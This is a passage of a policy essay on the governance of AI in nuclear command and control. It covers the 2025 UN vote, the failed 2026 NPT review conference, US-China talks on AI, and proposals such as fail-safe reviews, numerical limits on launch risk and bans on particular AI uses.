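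The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed country voted in favour. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists these countries' votes and several of their reasons. The United States, Britain and France voted against because the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Russia voted against because it thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Israel and North Korea also voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained. China's reasons were similar to those of the other recognised nuclear powers. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how countries manage their command systems and what they disclose about them.

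The American, British and French complaint is accurate, since the Assembly mentioned benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as checking that countries have given up weapons. But all three governments had already promised human control over actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions, which is close to what the Assembly demanded. They seem to have objected less to human control than to other countries telling them how to ensure it. Mennesson and Harjani similarly suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

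### The 2026 treaty conference

Negotiators had another chance in May 2026, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York for a four-week review conference. It was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, called the failure "disastrous for this regime" in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

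The conference apparently failed because the United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme, not because of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Even a successful conference would probably have achieved nothing on AI, because negotiators had already dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command, according to the news site InDepthNews. It reported that only Russia had opposed the passage in earlier drafts. If so, the United States, Britain and France were willing to accept some shared language on the subject, despite their votes at the UN five months earlier.

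### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China said little about AI and nuclear weapons for most of Trump's second term. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, but no further talks had followed by May 2026. That month, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) urged Trump to reaffirm human control and let experts discuss AI in nuclear operations. Trump and Xi met in Beijing the same month, but neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology issues such as AI, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

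The United States and China made more progress in September, when Xi visited Washington. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers, while the Chinese statement calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

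The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

As Bessent described it, the understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional operations, which could escalate into nuclear war. A nuclear attack would surely count as a major operation too. But the understanding is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a launch without controlling it, for example by turning a key on a computer's instruction. It is unclear whether the understanding would affect AI that only advises commanders. Trump and Xi expect to meet again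 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why software is hard to check from outside

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but the photographs cannot show whether the software in a command post needs human approval before it acts. The manual and automatic modes of Lowther and McGiffin's system could run on the same computers. If a single setting separated them, the owner could switch modes minutes after the inspectors left.

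Reading the program would help inspectors only a little. They would have to confirm that the same code was running on every relevant machine, and check again after each update. Even then, if the system used AI, they could not tell from the code what it would do in a crisis. A government that opened its software to a rival would also help the rival attack it, so governments have most reason to refuse the access that would make their promises convincing.

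Human control also depends on how people behave. An inspector might confirm that an officer sits at the console, but examining the equipment can't show whether that officer, tired on a night shift, would question the software or defer to it out of automation bias.

These difficulties also arise without AI, since outsiders still don't know how much freedom Perimeter's crew has. A secret system that included AI would probably be harder to understand.

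Physical barriers are easier to check than code. If a launch circuit had a gap that only a person could close, by turning a key or plugging in a cable, an inspector could see the gap regardless of what software ran on either side of it. This would help verify a promise like section 1638, which concerns the execution of an order, but it would not show how the president came to give the order. The promises about informing decisions would do the most to limit AI's influence but are also the hardest to verify.

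Governments would still have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret buildings, and they are moving away from agreements that allow such inspections. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

### Reviews that countries carry out themselves

Because foreign inspection is difficult, many proposals rely on each country to examine its own systems. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and regular examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

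Williams argues that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also wants governments to look beyond the launch decision, because AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. AI developers and nuclear officers could spot the dangers, but they rarely work together. The developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many of the officers do not understand advanced AI.

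Odom made a similar demand for independence after the false alarms of 1980. But finding a fault does not guarantee a repair, as the Air Force's slow progress with its warning computers showed. A review could make a country's forces safer without reassuring its rivals, who would probably never see the results. But a government could start one without waiting for anyone else, because a review requires no foreign access.

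### Numerical limits on risk

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes replacing rules about human involvement with a limit on the risk of an accidental launch, an approach borrowed from civil nuclear power. It suggests a maximum of 1 in 10 million a year. For comparison, American regulators decided in 1986 that the chance of a large radioactive release should be below 1 in a million for each year a reactor operates. Each country could meet the launch limit in its own way, so the same rule could apply to very different command systems.

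To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an "event tree", which follows an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. One of Saltini and Pan's examples begins with an AI that invents threat data. The following numbers are invented. Suppose this happens once in ten years, backup systems miss 1 in 100 such errors, officers miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and leaders then order a launch 1 time in 1,000. The annual risk is

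1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million,

which is within the limit. If the officers came to rely on the same AI and missed half of the errors, the risk would be

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 2 million,

which is five times the limit. Officers check the data and leaders make the decision in both cases, so a promise to keep a human in the loop would not distinguish between them. This is why Saltini and Pan think such promises can create a false sense of security.

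Nobody can confirm a risk of 1 in 10 million a year by waiting for accidents, so the result depends on estimates for each step. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods deal poorly with human behaviour and organisational culture, which determine how many errors the officers would miss. They also accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but think trying would still be useful because it would show how little a simple promise of human control guarantees. Trying might also identify the safeguard whose failure would matter most, even if the overall estimate was unreliable.

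### Bans on particular uses

A narrower approach is to forbid AI from performing named tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts of the system, such as launch authority. It draws on a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists, who knew of no agreed American guidance for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command. They also noted that the American system was still early in its modernisation, so engineers could build such rules into its design.

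In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes that nuclear powers hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A ban on a specific task is clearer than a promise of human control, because an engineer can usually tell whether a design violates it. Such bans are harder to write for tasks further from the launch. If a rule forbids AI from recommending a nuclear strike, for instance, officials would have to decide whether a tool that ranks the president's options violates it.

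The federation also recommends asking, before installing any AI, whether a change of doctrine or simpler equipment would bring the same benefit with less risk. If the aim is to give a president more time, deciding not to launch on warning might achieve more than faster software. To reduce the risk of miscalculation, Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. He also proposes independent audits and regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations.

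### Exchanging information

Governments could also explain their fears to one another without revealing their code. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that the United States or China share its analysis of particular systems, especially those that use AI, and say how dangerous it thinks they are. The other country could then comment or correct mistakes. Brookings describes a similar dialogue in which each side would explain how it identifies and reduces a risk that both recognise, with no need to negotiate a treaty.

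Such conversations could help because countries may prepare for systems that do not exist. Participants in the federation's workshop worried that a government might assume the worst about a rival, for instance that it had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. A country that believed this might put its own forces on higher alert. But a rival could lie about its systems, and a government that suspected a lie might not be reassured.

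The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create could have a more immediate use in checking false reports. If American officials had been able to ask Beijing quickly about the cargo when the false report about a Chinese ship circulated in 2026, they might have exposed the mistake sooner, provided they were willing to ask and to believe the answer.

### Whether an uncheckable promise is worth having

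Chatham House considers the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi useful even though it included no inspections. It reduced concern that major powers might automate their launch decisions, and it showed that they could agree on something in this area. A promise can also influence decisions inside a government. An officer who opposes a dangerous project can cite the official policy against it, and a contractor who wants to sell an automatic launch system must first persuade somebody to change that policy.

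Other countries could also detect some violations without inspecting any software. A leader who automated nuclear weapons to frighten an enemy, as in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, would have to announce it for the threat to work, and the announcement would show that the leader had broken a promise. The promise offers much less protection against a secret system built to reassure its owner, as Perimeter apparently was.

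Sceptics reply that governments gave up nothing by promising human control over the launch decision, because none had planned to give that decision to a machine. Singer thinks this is why Biden and Xi agreed so easily. The UN vote supports the sceptics, since governments that had readily promised human control declined to vote for a resolution asking them to explain how they maintained it.

A promise that requires a government to give up nothing now might still be valuable later. If AI improves so much that a frightened government is tempted to automate retaliation, opponents of automation would have an existing policy to defend. But a government frightened enough to build the system might also withdraw the policy.

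Unlike promises about the launch decision itself, promises about how AI informs that decision would require militaries to give up some uses of AI that they want. For example, the United States might have to reject a faster warning tool if officers did not have time to check its output. Publicly rejecting a tool for that reason would give rivals better evidence of a government's intentions than another statement about the launch decision.
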